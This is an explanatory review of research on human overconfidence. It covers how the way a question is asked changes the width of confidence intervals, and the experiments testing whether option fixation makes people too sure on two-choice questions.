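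The objection based on a fixed confidence level also assumes that people aim for the level the researcher requests. Langnickel and Zeisberger cast doubt on this by finding that felt confidence does not change with the requested level. They also found that felt confidence varies widely, but this does not revive the regression argument, because the researcher still does not sort the intervals by felt confidence. A mismatch between the requested level and the level people aim for does affect what a low ratio means. A person who aims for 60% when asked for 90% will give intervals about half as wide as the researcher wanted, even if they judge accurately how much they know.

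Juslin's group later proposed that the intervals are systematically too narrow. In *Subjective Probability Intervals*, Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) found that overconfidence almost disappeared when participants stated the probability that a given interval contained the quantity, instead of producing the interval themselves. They tentatively suggest that people recall a small sample of values and assume the full set has the same spread, although a small sample usually understates it.

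Evidence for a systematic error also comes from a method that does not ask people for bounds. Soll and colleagues had participants divide probability among a set of ranges that covered all the possible values. They measured how concentrated each person's distribution was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every range gets the same probability and 1 if a single range gets all of it. In three experiments, the participants' distributions were about as concentrated as the real distributions, but more concentrated than they should have been given how little the participants knew about the real ones.

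## How much does the width depend on how the question is asked?

Some of the intervals that Soll and Klayman collected were much closer to the right width than others. Part of this variation came from the way they asked, which in principle should make no difference. One of their questions was about the year in which a hot air balloon first flew, and there are at least three ways to ask for an 80% interval for it:

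- In the range format, a single question asks for two years, and the person must be 80% sure that the flight took place between them.
- In the two-point format, one question asks for a year so early that the person is 90% sure the flight came later. A separate question asks for a year so late that they are 90% sure the flight came earlier.
- The three-fractile format adds a third question, which asks for the median.

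If the tails are equal, the two bounds are the 10th and 90th fractiles in all three formats, so someone who took their answers from a fixed subjective probability distribution would give the same two years in each format.

### One question, two or three

In Soll and Klayman's first experiment, 32 students answered 50 questions, each with cues to help them estimate the answer. Their 80% intervals contained the true value 39% of the time in the range format and 57% in the two-point format. The intervals were 47% as wide as they should have been in the range format and 68% in the two-point format, as measured by the MEAD/MAD ratio, which compares the error that people's intervals imply with the error they actually make.

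Splitting the question in two therefore made the intervals about 45% wider relative to the students' errors, which explains nearly all of the gain in hits. On a normal curve, 80% intervals with 0.47 and 0.68 of the right width would contain the truth 45% and 62% of the time, a gain of 17 points compared with the 18 observed. Both observed hit rates are 5 or 6 points below these predictions, and random error in the widths could explain that shortfall. The students were no more consistent with two questions than with one. Their two-point intervals were still too narrow and would have had to be nearly 50% wider to be the right width.

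Soll and Klayman also asked the students how many of their 50 intervals contained the true value. For 80% intervals, the number should have been 40. The students estimated 31 on average, and the actual number was 24, so their average estimate accounted for 9 of the 16 missing hits.

Two further experiments tested the three-fractile format:

| Experiment | Participants | Format | Hit rate of 80% intervals |
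|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 students | Range | 39% |
| 1 | 32 students | Two-point | 57% |
| 2 | 30 MBA students | Three-fractile | 66% |
| 3 | 42 people | Two-point | 51% |
| 3 | 42 people | Three-fractile | 59% |

The 66% in the second experiment is the best result of the five, but the MBA students differed from the participants in the first experiment, so that result does not show how much asking for the median helped. The third experiment compared the two formats directly and found that asking for the median raised the hit rate by 8 points. Hit rates for both formats were 6 or 7 points lower there than in the earlier experiments, so changing the people and the questions moved the hit rate almost as much as adding the median did.

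The whole gain in the third experiment came from one of its two domains. If the domains had equal numbers of questions, asking for the median raised the hit rate in that domain by about 16 points. Two domains are too few to tell whether the median helps with certain kinds of quantity or the difference was due to chance.

The number of people matters too, because some are consistently more overconfident than others. Suppose individual hit rates have a standard deviation of 18 percentage points and 42 participants are split evenly between two formats. The two groups' averages would typically differ by 5 or 6 points even if the formats worked equally well, so a gap of 8 points is weak evidence. The gap of 18 points between the range and two-point formats is much harder to attribute to chance, even with only 32 students.

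Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, also got wider intervals by asking "more than" and "less than" questions separately. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel and colleagues, 2020) reports that one group in that comparison gave both bounds in answer to a single question, while two other groups gave one bound each. Nobody in those two groups thought about the quantity twice, so the extra width must have come from considering one bound on its own. Soll and Klayman's suggestion that several questions lead people to gather more evidence would need some adjustment to explain this case.

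Wider intervals do not always contain the true value more often, though. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, asked 103 Pittsburgh residents to forecast the city's high temperature one month ahead. Everyone gave a 90% interval in the range format and gave the 5th and 95th fractiles separately (the two-point format). The intervals averaged 24 degrees Fahrenheit wide in the range format and 33 in the two-point format, but in each format 74% of them contained the actual temperature.

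This result is weaker evidence against Soll and Klayman than it looks. A few very wide answers raised the average in the two-point format, and eight of them reached below 30°F or above 119°F. Everyone answered about the same temperature in both formats, so people could carry their bounds over from one to the other. The experiment asked about only one quantity, so the hit rate depends heavily on whether the weather that month was typical. When Haran and colleagues asked 24 other people for a 90% range for the temperature in Washington, DC, only 7 of the ranges contained it.

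### Judging an interval instead of producing one

In all of these formats, people supply the bounds, but the asker can instead supply them and ask for a probability. In 1999, Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson compared requests for an interval with questions such as how likely it is that Burma has more than 75 million inhabitants. People's probabilities were fairly realistic, but their intervals were extremely overconfident.

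Overconfidence varies with the format of the question, which psychologists call format dependence. Later work by Juslin's group found this across three formats that should all draw on the same beliefs. People showed almost no overconfidence on two-alternative questions, were slightly overconfident when they gave the probability from 0% to 100% that a single statement was true, and were far too confident when they produced intervals.

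The comparison is somewhat biased against intervals, because a question about whether Burma has more than 75 million people concerns only one end of the distribution, while an interval can miss at either end. If each bound of a person's 90% intervals is wrong 15% of the time instead of 5%, the person is overconfident by 10 percentage points on each bound but by 20 on the interval.

Budescu and Du (2007), in *Coherence and Consistency of Investors' Probability Judgments*, removed this difference by scoring both kinds of answer in the same way. Their participants judged the probability that each stock in a random sample would reach a certain price, and also gave a median and 50%, 70% and 90% intervals for its future price. Budescu and Du then converted the intervals into probabilities. For example, a 50% interval from $30 to $48 with equal tails implies a 25% chance that the price will end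 above $48. They compared these implied probabilities with the stated ones and found no evidence that either format was worse calibrated.

Scoring cannot be the whole explanation, because a difference also appears when people judge the same intervals that others produced. In *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) drew countries at random from a United Nations list of 188. They asked 20 students to give the smallest interval that they were 50%, 75% or 100% sure contained a country's population. Each student gave 40 intervals at each level. Another 20 students each saw the 120 intervals of one student in the first group, in random order, and rated the probability that each interval contained the true population.

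The two groups dealt with the same intervals, so their hit rates were the same and only their confidence could differ. The students who judged the intervals were overconfident by about 10 points, and those who produced them were significantly more overconfident (p < .005).

The choice of levels probably exaggerates the contrast between producing intervals and judging them. A third of the requests were for 100% intervals, where every miss counts against the producer and only an extremely wide range could be sure to avoid one. A student judging one of these intervals could give it a 70% chance of containing the answer.

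After judging 120 intervals, the second group produced their own intervals for the same countries. Although they had been cautious when judging a few minutes earlier, they were then about as overconfident as the first group, who had never judged any.

Winman, Hansson and Juslin made the same comparison in the two experiments of *Subjective probability intervals*, and overconfidence almost vanished when people judged intervals instead of producing them. Age may also affect overconfidence differently in the two formats. In Hansson's thesis, *A naïve sampling model of intuitive confidence intervals*, overconfidence increased with age when people produced intervals but not when they judged probabilities.

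In the 2003 experiment, people judged someone else's interval, which may partly explain their lower confidence. A student who thinks Burma has about 50 million people will give a low probability to another student's range of 10 to 25 million. Hansson and colleagues think the advantage of judging depends on such differences in what people know and would disappear if the two students recalled exactly the same facts. They suggest that overlap in what students recalled may explain why those judging the intervals were still 10 points overconfident.

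Teigen and Jørgensen's results suggest that asking people to judge their own intervals could improve estimates. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* (Rinne and Mazzocco, 2013) describes the task. Participants gave ranges they were supposed to be 90% sure of for quantities such as the population of Spain, and later estimated how often those ranges would contain the truth. Some of these estimates were 50% or less. The hit rates were even lower, so the participants were still overconfident, but by much less than the 90% suggests. The four-step procedure therefore asks experts for their confidence after they have given the bounds.

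### The adaptive method

Judging a given interval produces a probability, but a planner may need a range at a particular level of confidence, such as 80%. Winman and colleagues developed a method that gets such a range using only probability judgments. They called it adaptive interval assessment, or ADINA, and Haran and colleagues describe how it works:

1. The asker decides on a confidence level, such as 80%.
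2. The asker chooses a value to build the interval around. This can be the judge's own best guess, another person's guess or a random number.
3. The judge sees an interval around that value and states the probability that it contains the truth.
4. If the probability is below 80%, the asker shows a wider interval. If it is above 80%, the asker shows a narrower one.
5. The judge keeps rating new intervals until the stated probability matches the chosen level, and the asker uses that interval.

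Suppose the judge's best guess for the population of Burma is 50 million. The asker first shows the range from 40 to 60 million, and the judge says there is a 50% chance that it contains the true population. The asker widens it to 30 to 70 million, and the judge says 70%. At 20 to 80 million the judge says 85%, so the asker narrows the range to 25 to 75 million. The judge says 80%, and the procedure ends without the judge having to choose a bound.

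Winman and colleagues found that intervals from this procedure were less overconfident than intervals that people produced directly, but their width may depend on the starting value. Suppose the judge's beliefs about Burma follow a normal curve with a mean of 50 million and a standard deviation of 20 million. An 80% interval around the judge's own guess would run from about 24 to 76 million. If the asker instead widens an interval around a random value of 150 million, it must run from about 33 to 267 million to hold the same 80% of the judge's distribution. The second interval is more than four times as wide as the first.

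A range built around the judge's own guess is more useful, but it may reduce overconfidence less. If Hansson and colleagues are right that people judge an interval more realistically when it comes from different knowledge, such a range should keep some of the original bias.

The starting interval may matter as well. Judges' stated probabilities vary somewhat at random, and the procedure ends as soon as one matches the target. If the asker starts with a narrow interval and widens it, an answer that happens to be too high will end the search early and leave the interval too narrow. If the asker starts with a very wide interval and narrows it, an answer that happens to be too low will leave it too wide. Running the procedure from both directions and averaging the results could reduce this problem.

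The benefit of the adaptive method also does not carry over. Haran and colleagues report that when people went back to giving ordinary intervals, their ranges became too narrow again. They conclude that the method did not change how people arrived at their estimates.

### The confidence level in the request

An asker can also change the confidence level. If people understood the request, their 90% intervals would be much wider than their 50% intervals, about 2.4 times as wide for a normal distribution.

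Teigen and Jørgensen found that interval width hardly changed across a wide range of instructions, including high and low percentages and verbal descriptions of confidence. Overconfidence therefore depended mostly on the confidence level requested. A person whose ranges always have a 45% chance of containing the truth is overconfident by 45 points if asked for 90% ranges, but by only 5 points if asked for 50% ranges. Teigen and Jørgensen found much less overconfidence at the 50% level, and when people could give any interval they liked without being given a confidence level.

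People sometimes give wider intervals when asked to be more certain, as the students in Hansson and colleagues' experiment did. Each student answered at all three confidence levels, which may have made it obvious that a 100% interval should be wider than a 50% one. If so, that would also explain why Alpert and Raiffa's 98% and 99.8% ranges, which came from separate groups, missed the true value almost equally often.

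Teigen and Jørgensen got wider intervals by asking people to exclude improbable upper and lower values instead of giving a range that probably contained the answer. But this kind of wording has limits. Alpert and Raiffa's request for "astonishingly" low and high values did only slightly better than their other wordings.

Budescu and Du's participants adjusted their intervals to the confidence level, but not by enough. Their 90% intervals were slightly too narrow, their 70% intervals were about right and their 50% intervals were slightly too wide. This happens when people start from a reasonable range and then widen or narrow it too little. On a normal curve, someone whose 50% interval extends 0.8 standard deviations on either side of the centre and whose 90% interval extends 1.4 will have hit rates of 58% and 84%. They are underconfident at the 50% level and overconfident at the 90% level,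 and their 90% interval is only 1.75 times as wide as their 50% one.

If this pattern is general, intervals at very low confidence levels should be much too wide. There is little published evidence on this, but in a comment on the blog post *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, one of the post's authors says that, according to the psychologist Don Moore, unpublished studies have found people's 20% intervals to be too wide.

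The confidence level at which overconfidence turns into underconfidence varies widely between studies. It was around 70% for Budescu and Du's participants, who had information about each stock in front of them, and above 80% for Tomassini and colleagues' trained auditors. For Alpert and Raiffa's students, who had to rely on memory, it was below 50%, if it existed at all.

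## What is option fixation?

In 2007, Sieck and colleagues proposed that overconfidence on two-alternative questions comes partly from option fixation, the tendency to evaluate only the more familiar answer. Someone who does this can feel sure of an answer without considering whether the alternative might be right. At the time, psychologists disagreed about whether overconfidence on such questions came from a bias in thinking.

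### Reasons for and against

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people are too sure of an answer because they rely more on reasons for it than on reasons against it. They had 73 volunteers in Oregon answer ten general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, in the usual way. For ten more questions, the volunteers had to write down every reason they could find for and against each answer before choosing one. Overconfidence fell from 9.1 to 2.8 percentage points.

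Only a little over a third of this improvement came from lower confidence, which dropped from 72.0% to 69.7%. The rest came from a rise in correct answers, from 62.9% to 66.9%, which could have been due to chance.

In a second experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote down just one or two reasons before stating their confidence. Koriat and colleagues compared each group's overconfidence with its own results on ordinary questions:

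| What people wrote | Overconfidence on ordinary questions | Overconfidence after writing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers (first experiment) | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| One supporting reason | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| One contradicting reason | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| One reason of each kind | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference, as Koriat and colleagues expected, presumably because people think of one anyway. Writing a contradicting reason significantly improved a separate measure of calibration, but the 2-point drop in overconfidence could have been due to chance. Writing one reason of each kind had a surprisingly weak effect. Koriat and colleagues noticed that people in this group often wrote a contradicting reason that merely qualified the supporting one.

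In the first experiment, confidence rose with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66), but had no correlation with the strength of the first reason for the rejected answer. Participants seem to have neglected the rejected answer, though the correlations may exaggerate how much. People usually pick the answer with the stronger case, so a strong reason for the rejected answer will often come with an even stronger one for the chosen answer, which pushes confidence back up.

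Other researchers had trouble repeating the benefit of listing reasons. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) reports that Fischhoff and MacGregor found in 1982 that listing contradicting reasons had no effect. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), lawyers predicted whether they would achieve their goals in a case, and those who had to think of reasons why they might not were no better calibrated.

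Sieck and colleagues suggest that people do not store their knowledge as lists of reasons for and against an answer, so asking for reasons disrupts their search of memory. Reasons against the answer they favour are especially hard to find, and someone who struggles to think of any may become more confident in that answer. In the second Oregon experiment, 11 of the 66 people asked for a contradicting reason wrote only or mostly supporting ones.

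### Explanations without a bias

Gigerenzer and colleagues argued that people judge their own knowledge well and look overconfident because researchers ask misleading questions. The team drew 25 West German cities at random and asked 80 students which city in each possible pair had more inhabitants. The students were 70.8% confident on average and got 71.7% right. On 50 questions from an earlier general-knowledge test, the same students were 66.7% confident and got 52.9% right.

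In 2000, Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies of two-alternative questions and found the same pattern. Overconfidence averaged 1 point in 35 randomly drawn sets of questions and 9 points in 95 sets chosen in other ways. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, so the difference came entirely from how many answers people got right.

Random sampling did not remove all overconfidence on hard questions, though. When Juslin and colleagues compared question sets of equal difficulty, all with fewer than 70% correct answers, overconfidence was 10 points in the selected sets and 5 in the random ones. Harvey (1997) noted in *Confidence in judgment* that some overconfidence seems to remain with representative questions.

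Juslin and colleagues attributed much of the remaining overconfidence to random error. Through regression to the mean, random error makes a person's most confident answers look overconfident. It also inflates confidence at the bottom of a scale that starts at 50%, because someone who should say 50% can only err upwards. They proposed that overconfidence on easy questions as well as hard ones would be clear evidence of a bias. They found no study with randomly drawn questions, more than 75% correct answers and significant overconfidence, and wrote that the idea of a processing bias was "approaching the status of a dogma".

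This is a demanding test because random error tends to produce underconfidence on easy questions, where someone who should say 100% can only err downwards. A modest bias towards overconfidence could go unnoticed because the two effects would cancel.

Random error can produce overconfidence even when people are unbiased, so the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy is weak evidence about its cause. Sieck and colleagues instead asked how confidence should change if people had to consider the answer they usually neglect. To predict this, they needed a model of how people reach an answer.

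### The model on one question

They called it the Assess-Search-Construct model. Sieck, in *Why Overconfidence Occurs and How to Overcome It*, a plain-language account of the research, illustrates it with a question about car insurance. If you have caused an accident, which type of insurance would cover damage to your own car, collision or liability? The right answer is collision. Suppose a student is drawn to liability:

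1. **Assess.** The student reads the question and one answer immediately feels more familiar. "Liability" seems to go with causing an accident, and this feeling comes before the student has consciously recalled anything about insurance. The student tentatively assumes that liability is right.
2. **Search.** The student searches memory using "liability" and key words from the question, such as "accident" and "damage", as cues. This might bring back the fact that drivers must pay for damage they cause, or that many places require liability insurance. "Collision" is not one of the cues, so what the student knows about collision insurance tends not to come to mind.
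3. **Construct.** The student builds these facts into an explanation of why liability is right: the driver caused the accident, so the driver is liable, so liability insurance pays. If the explanation seems complete and coherent enough, the student chooses liability.

The student's confidence then depends on how good the explanation seems and how easily the facts came to mind. The choice feels like a guess if no facts come to mind, but the student may feel certain if many do and they fit together well.

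In this example every fact the student recalled was true. But the student overlooked that liability insurance pays for damage to other people's property, and might have noticed this by thinking about collision insurance. The explanation already seemed good enough, so the student had no reason to look further. Sieck and colleagues cite Rozenblit and Keil's finding that people believe their explanations are more detailed and complete than they are.

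Fixating on one answer saves effort, and Sieck and colleagues think it reduces accuracy only slightly, since the more familiar answer is often right. It may also be a habit that works well outside tests, where people rarely have a complete list of options to compare. They often consider one at a time and stop when they find one that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Fixation becomes a problem when someone needs to know how likely their preferred answer is to be right, because that also depends on how good the alternative is.

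### Why a weak case for the other answer matters

The neglected answer does not need a strong case to lower confidence. Suppose the student judges each answer separately, as if it were a statement in a true/false test, and gives liability a 90% chance of being true and collision a 30% chance. The two add up to 120%, but exactly one answer is right, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. Sieck and colleagues correct for this by dividing the probability of the chosen answer by the sum of the two:

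confidence in A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

For liability this gives 90/120, or 75%. A case for collision that the student found rather unconvincing has taken 15 points off their confidence.

The correction lowers confidence whenever the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, so the surer people are of their favourite, the weaker the case for the other answer needs to be to reduce their confidence. Someone who is 90% sure of the favourite loses confidence if the other answer seems more than 10% likely, while someone who is 60% sure loses confidence only if it seems more than 40% likely. If it seemed 30% likely to the second person, the correction would raise their confidence to 67%.

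The model does not predict perfect calibration even if people consider both answers. Familiarity determines which answer they choose, but their confidence depends on what they remember and how well they can explain it, and familiarity is only loosely related to these. A student who knows a lot about insurance may pick "liability" because the word feels right, then recall many facts about it and become very sure. The model therefore predicts only that overconfidence will fall when people stop fixating, not by how much. Some overconfidence could remain, or people could become underconfident, and either result would fit the model, which makes it harder to prove wrong.

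### Three predictions

The main prediction is that independent assessment will reduce overconfidence. In this procedure, a person first chooses an answer, then sees the question again with only one of the answers. They state the probability, from 0% to 100%, that it is true, imagining that they have seen no other. They then do the same for the other answer. In the usual procedure, people state only how sure they are of their choice, and nothing prompts them to search memory using the other answer as a cue. Judging each answer alone makes them more likely to use both as cues and to try to explain why each might be right.

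Independent assessment should also make confidence depend more on how plausible the foil is. A student might correctly favour collision and give it an 80% chance. If the foil is liability, the student might give liability 40%, and the corrected confidence would be 67%. If the foil is less tempting, such as comprehensive insurance, the student might give it 10%, and the corrected confidence would be 89%. Under the usual procedure, a student who ignores the foil should be about equally sure in both cases.

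The third prediction concerns whether people choose an answer before stating their confidence. Some researchers skip the choice and ask only for the probability that one of the answers is right. Several earlier experiments had found more overconfidence with this method. Sieck and colleagues propose that asking for confidence separately, after the choice, encourages people to look for new information, which makes them more likely to think about the neglected answer. With independent assessment, people already think about that answer, so choosing first should have little or no further effect. This prediction tests the model better than the earlier finding does, because Sieck and colleagues already knew of that finding when they wrote the model.

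### What the rival models predict

*Integration of the ecological and error models of overconfidence* (Dougherty, 2001) uses a memory model called Minerva-DM, in which people choose the answer that feels more familiar. Their confidence is its familiarity divided by the total familiarity of both answers. If liability has a familiarity of 6 and collision of 4, the person chooses liability with 60% confidence. Sieck and colleagues use the same calculation to combine separate judgments, but in Minerva-DM people already do it in their heads, so considering each answer separately should make no difference. Overconfidence comes instead from random variation in the model's output. Dougherty confirmed in three experiments that overconfidence falls with more experience and better-encoded memories.

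The neglected answer also plays no role in Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory of probabilistic mental models. When people don't know which of two German cities is larger, they look for a cue that separates them, such as whether only one has a football team in the Bundesliga, the top German league. The city with a team was larger in 91% of such pairs among cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Someone who has learned this will choose the city with the team and be 91% confident, which leaves 9% for the other city. The same cue determines the choice and both probabilities, so independent assessment should not reduce overconfidence, and asking for a choice first should not matter.

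Gigerenzer and colleagues used this theory to explain why asking for contradicting reasons had so little effect in the second Oregon experiment. A person asked for a contradicting reason looks for another cue. If the cue points to the other answer, confidence falls. If it supports the original choice, the person has to keep looking and collects more support along the way, so confidence rises. They treated these outcomes as equally likely and concluded that confidence would not change on average, which follows only if the rises and falls are also about equal in size. The argument also does not explain the first Oregon experiment, in which overconfidence fell by more than two thirds.

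The argument recruitment model of Yates and colleagues is the closest to option fixation. In this model, people look for reasons for and against both answers but favour whichever side comes to mind first, so they do consider the less favoured answer, but in a biased way. Sieck and colleagues argue that drawing attention to that answer would not remove the bias, since a student who favours liability would keep finding reasons against collision. The model also does not explain why choosing an answer first would reduce overconfidence. If people gathered more biased reasons after choosing, their overconfidence should increase.

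The two models make different predictions only if the bias stays with the original favourite. If a student who sees only "collision" temporarily favours it, and so finds reasons for it, the argument recruitment model would also predict a drop in overconfidence. If overconfidence did drop when people assessed each answer independently, that would support the idea that they give the other answer too little weight, but it wouldn't show whether they neglect it or search unfairly for evidence about it.

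Option fixation is harder to test against models of random error. Sieck and colleagues complain that these models give little guidance about when a change of procedure should affect overconfidence, but can explain almost any result afterwards by assuming that the procedure changed the amount of error. A supporter of random error could still make at least one prediction in advance. Independent assessment produces two judgments about each question, and combining them should cancel some of the error, so overconfidence might fall slightly even if nobody fixates on an answer.

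The change of scale is another possible cause, because independent assessment lets people give ratings below 50%. Gigerenzer and colleagues found little sign that the scale matters by itself. In their second experiment, 47 students used a scale from 0% to 100% to rate their chosen answers. Only 1.1% of the ratings were below 50%, and these students were no less overconfident than those who used the usual scale.

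## What did the experiments on option fixation find?

Sieck and colleagues tested the model in two experiments with psychology students at Ohio State University. Both experiments quizzed them on personal finance, a subject in which overconfident people may lose money and see no reason to learn more.

### The quiz and the four procedures

The quiz came from a test that 4,024 American high-school seniors had already taken. Each question originally had four possible answers. On the car insurance question, 51.3% of the seniors correctly chose collision, 35.0% liability, 10.5% comprehensive and 3.1% term.

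Sieck and colleagues reduced each question to two answers, the right one and a foil. The plausible foil was the most popular wrong answer (here liability), and the implausible foil was the second most popular (comprehensive). They dropped the least popular answer because almost everyone avoided it in a pilot test.

In the first experiment, 184 students answered 30 questions, half with plausible foils and half with implausible ones. Each student followed one of four procedures:

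| | Chooses an answer first | Makes no choice |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the answers jointly | Picks an answer, then states 50% to 100% confidence in it (the standard procedure) | Rates both answers, and the two ratings must add up to 100% |
| Judges each answer independently | Picks an answer, then sees each answer alone and rates it from 0% to 100% | Sees and rates one answer, then sees and rates the other |

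The experiment had a 2 × 2 × 2 design that crossed joint or independent judgment with choosing or not choosing and with plausible or implausible foils. When students made no choice, the researchers treated the higher-rated answer as the choice and broke ties at random.

Independent ratings of the two answers need not add up to 100%, so Sieck and colleagues normalised them by dividing the rating of the chosen answer by the sum of both ratings.

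### What changed in the first experiment

Students who judged the answers independently were less confident and less overconfident than those who judged them jointly. Sieck and colleagues published the averages only as graphs, but if the groups were of equal size, the reported test statistics imply that both measures were about 7 percentage points lower. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so the improvement came from lower confidence.

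The model also predicted that independent assessment would make people more sensitive to the foil. Sieck and colleagues measured sensitivity with an effect size, d. They took the difference between each student's average confidence with implausible and with plausible foils, and divided the mean of these differences by their standard deviation. They did the same for accuracy:

| Procedure | Effect of the foil on confidence (d) | Effect of the foil on accuracy (d) |
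|---|---|---|
| Joint, with choice (standard) | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Joint, no choice | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Independent, with choice | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Independent, no choice | 0.65 | 0.70 |

If the differences follow a normal curve, a d of 0.15 means that only about 56% of students were more confident when the foil was implausible, while a d of 0.67 means that about 75% were. Under the standard procedure, then, the foil strongly affected students' accuracy but hardly affected their confidence.

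However, the gain in sensitivity was small in percentage points. The test statistics imply that plausible foils lowered accuracy by about 10 points, but confidence by only roughly 1 point when students judged the answers jointly and 2 or 3 points when they judged them independently. The effect sizes look large because the change in confidence varied little from student to student.

A flat level of confidence also doesn't prove that students ignored the foil. A student who firmly believes that liability insurance covers the driver's own car will confidently give the wrong answer when liability is the foil. When the foil is comprehensive instead, the same student might work out that collision is the better answer and be just as sure. Average confidence would stay the same and accuracy would rise, even though the student had considered both answers each time.

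The results partly supported the prediction about choosing first. Students who judged the answers jointly were less confident if they chose first, as in earlier research. Choosing first made little difference to the confidence of students who judged the answers independently, as the model predicted. But the same interaction was not significant for overconfidence, which the theory is supposed to explain. Accuracy had also shifted, because students who judged jointly without choosing did about 4 points worse than the others on the easier questions.

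### Why the hard-easy effect remained

Overconfidence was about 8 points higher with plausible foils than with implausible ones. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, in which people are more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, and often underconfident on very easy ones. Independent assessment did not significantly reduce this effect, which looks like a failure because people who took the foil into account should have lowered their confidence on the harder questions.

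Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, gives a reason not to read much into this. Merkle, who was one of the researchers behind the option fixation experiments, worked out when the effect must appear. Let d now stand for the proportion of correct answers on a test and f for average confidence, so that overconfidence is f − d. Over a series of tests, the covariance between accuracy and overconfidence is:

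cov(d, f − d) = sd(d) × [sd(f) × corr(d, f) − sd(d)]

The hard-easy effect is present whenever this covariance is negative. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the covariance is negative if average confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does.

Even a perfectly calibrated judge meets this condition. Suppose a judge takes several ten-question tests and is rightly 70% sure of every answer, but by luck gets six right on one test and eight on another. The judge is 10 points overconfident on the first test and 10 points underconfident on the second, so the first test looks "hard" and seems to have produced overconfidence.

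Merkle also examined judges whose stated confidence contains random error. For two-alternative questions on which warranted confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the hard-easy effect is certain to appear if the variance of the error is below 0.167. Juslin's group estimated that variance at 0.015 to 0.03. Merkle concludes that nearly all judges show the effect in realistic experiments, so its presence cannot favour one theory of confidence over another. By this reasoning, the unreduced hard-easy effect does not count against option fixation, but a reduction would have been only weak support for it.

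### Explaining why each answer is true

Independent assessment only encourages people to think about both answers, so in the second experiment Sieck and colleagues tried to make sure they did. They gave 141 students the same 30 questions and three procedures. Two were the standard procedure and independent assessment after a choice. In the third, students chose an answer and then saw each answer alone. For each one, they had to assume it was true, type an explanation of why, and rate the probability that it really was true.

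Judging by the test statistics, normalised confidence averaged about 10 points lower in the two independent conditions than under the standard procedure. Overconfidence was highest under the standard procedure and lowest when students wrote explanations, a gap of 7 to 9 points.

The benefit of the writing itself is less certain. Students who judged independently without writing had unexpectedly low accuracy on questions with implausible foils, about 5 points below students who followed the same procedure in the first experiment. Sieck and colleagues suspect this was chance. Each point of lost accuracy adds a point of overconfidence, so a chance drop in that group's accuracy could have made the written explanations look more helpful than they were.

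Sieck and colleagues also report that writing explanations made students significantly underconfident with "hard foils." If they mean the plausible foils, students must have been underconfident with the implausible ones too, because overconfidence was lower there. This fits the model, which predicts only that overconfidence will fall, but it is hard to recommend the method without knowing when it will cause underconfidence.

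Sensitivity to the foil was weaker than before. The effect sizes for confidence were 0.03 under the standard procedure, 0.13 with independent assessment and 0.40 with written explanations. This order fits the theory, but the interaction was not significant. Independent assessment after a choice had given an effect size of 0.67 in the first experiment, with the same procedure and questions, and Sieck and colleagues had no explanation for the drop to 0.13.

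### Does lower confidence show that people had neglected an answer?

In both experiments, independent assessment with normalised ratings produced less overconfidence. The evidence that option fixation explains this difference is indirect, because nobody observed what the students retrieved from memory. Their typed explanations could have given some idea, but Sieck and colleagues used the writing task only to change people's judgments.

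The experiments' best evidence about the process is the raw ratings. In the first experiment, students who had chosen an answer and then judged independently gave the higher-rated answer at least 75% on 61% of the questions. In 23% of the cases where one answer got more than 75%, the other got more than 25%, so the two added up to more than 100%. Among students who had made no choice, the figure was 43%. People can evidently find both answers fairly plausible, but random error might also produce such ratings, and it could lower confidence without any new search of memory.

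Suppose a student has no idea which of two answers is correct, so the right rating for each is 50%, but every rating is 15 points too high or too low with equal probability. If the ratings must add up to 100%, the student gives one answer 65% and the other 35%, and the researchers record 65% confidence. If the student rates each answer independently, half the time one rating is too high and the other too low, which again gives 65%. The other half of the time, both are too high or both are too low, and scaling them to add up to 100% gives 50%. Average confidence falls to 57.5% even though the student has thought of nothing new.

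Now suppose that one answer deserves 75% and the other 25%. Joint ratings with the same error average 75%, and normalised independent ratings average 76%. The error lowers confidence when the foil is as tempting as the right answer and leaves it nearly unchanged when the foil is weak:

| | Joint ratings | Independent ratings, normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers deserve 50% | 65% | 57.5% |
| One deserves 75%, the other 25% | 75% | 76% |
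| Difference | 10 points | 19 points |

So random error alone can produce lower confidence and greater sensitivity to the foil, the two main findings of the first experiment. An error of 15 points is realistic, since the variances estimated by Juslin's group correspond to a standard deviation of 12 to 17 points. But random error probably does not account for the whole effect. The drop it produces is 7.5 points for pure guesses and disappears for better-known answers, so it could produce an average drop of 7 points only if students were guessing on nearly every question.

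This explanation assumes that the new procedure changed only how the ratings are combined. It therefore avoids Sieck and colleagues' objection that error models assume a change in the amount of error. The dispute continued after the experiments. In *The role of random error in confidence judgment*, Olsson, Juslin and Winman (2008) replied to a further article by Merkle, Sieck and Van Zandt. Merkle also notes that the error term in error models can imitate several systematic biases, so a model of random error may fit the data well even if people do fixate.

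Normalising is also a problem if people rate each answer as if it stood alone on a true/false test, because such ratings leave open that both answers are true or that neither is. If the ratings are 80% and 40% and are treated as independent, there is a 48% chance (0.8 × 0.6) that only the favourite is true and an 8% chance (0.4 × 0.2) that only the other is. Since exactly one answer is true, confidence in the favourite should be 48/56, or 86%, but normalising gives 80/120, or 67%.

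Under this alternative rule, confidence rises whenever the other answer gets less than 50%. The rule overadjusts confidence if both ratings rest on the same memories, because it then counts the same evidence twice. But according to the option-fixation account, assessing the answers independently leads people to search memory separately for each one, and the alternative rule makes most sense in that case. Part of the improvement in calibration therefore depends on the researchers' choice of formula.

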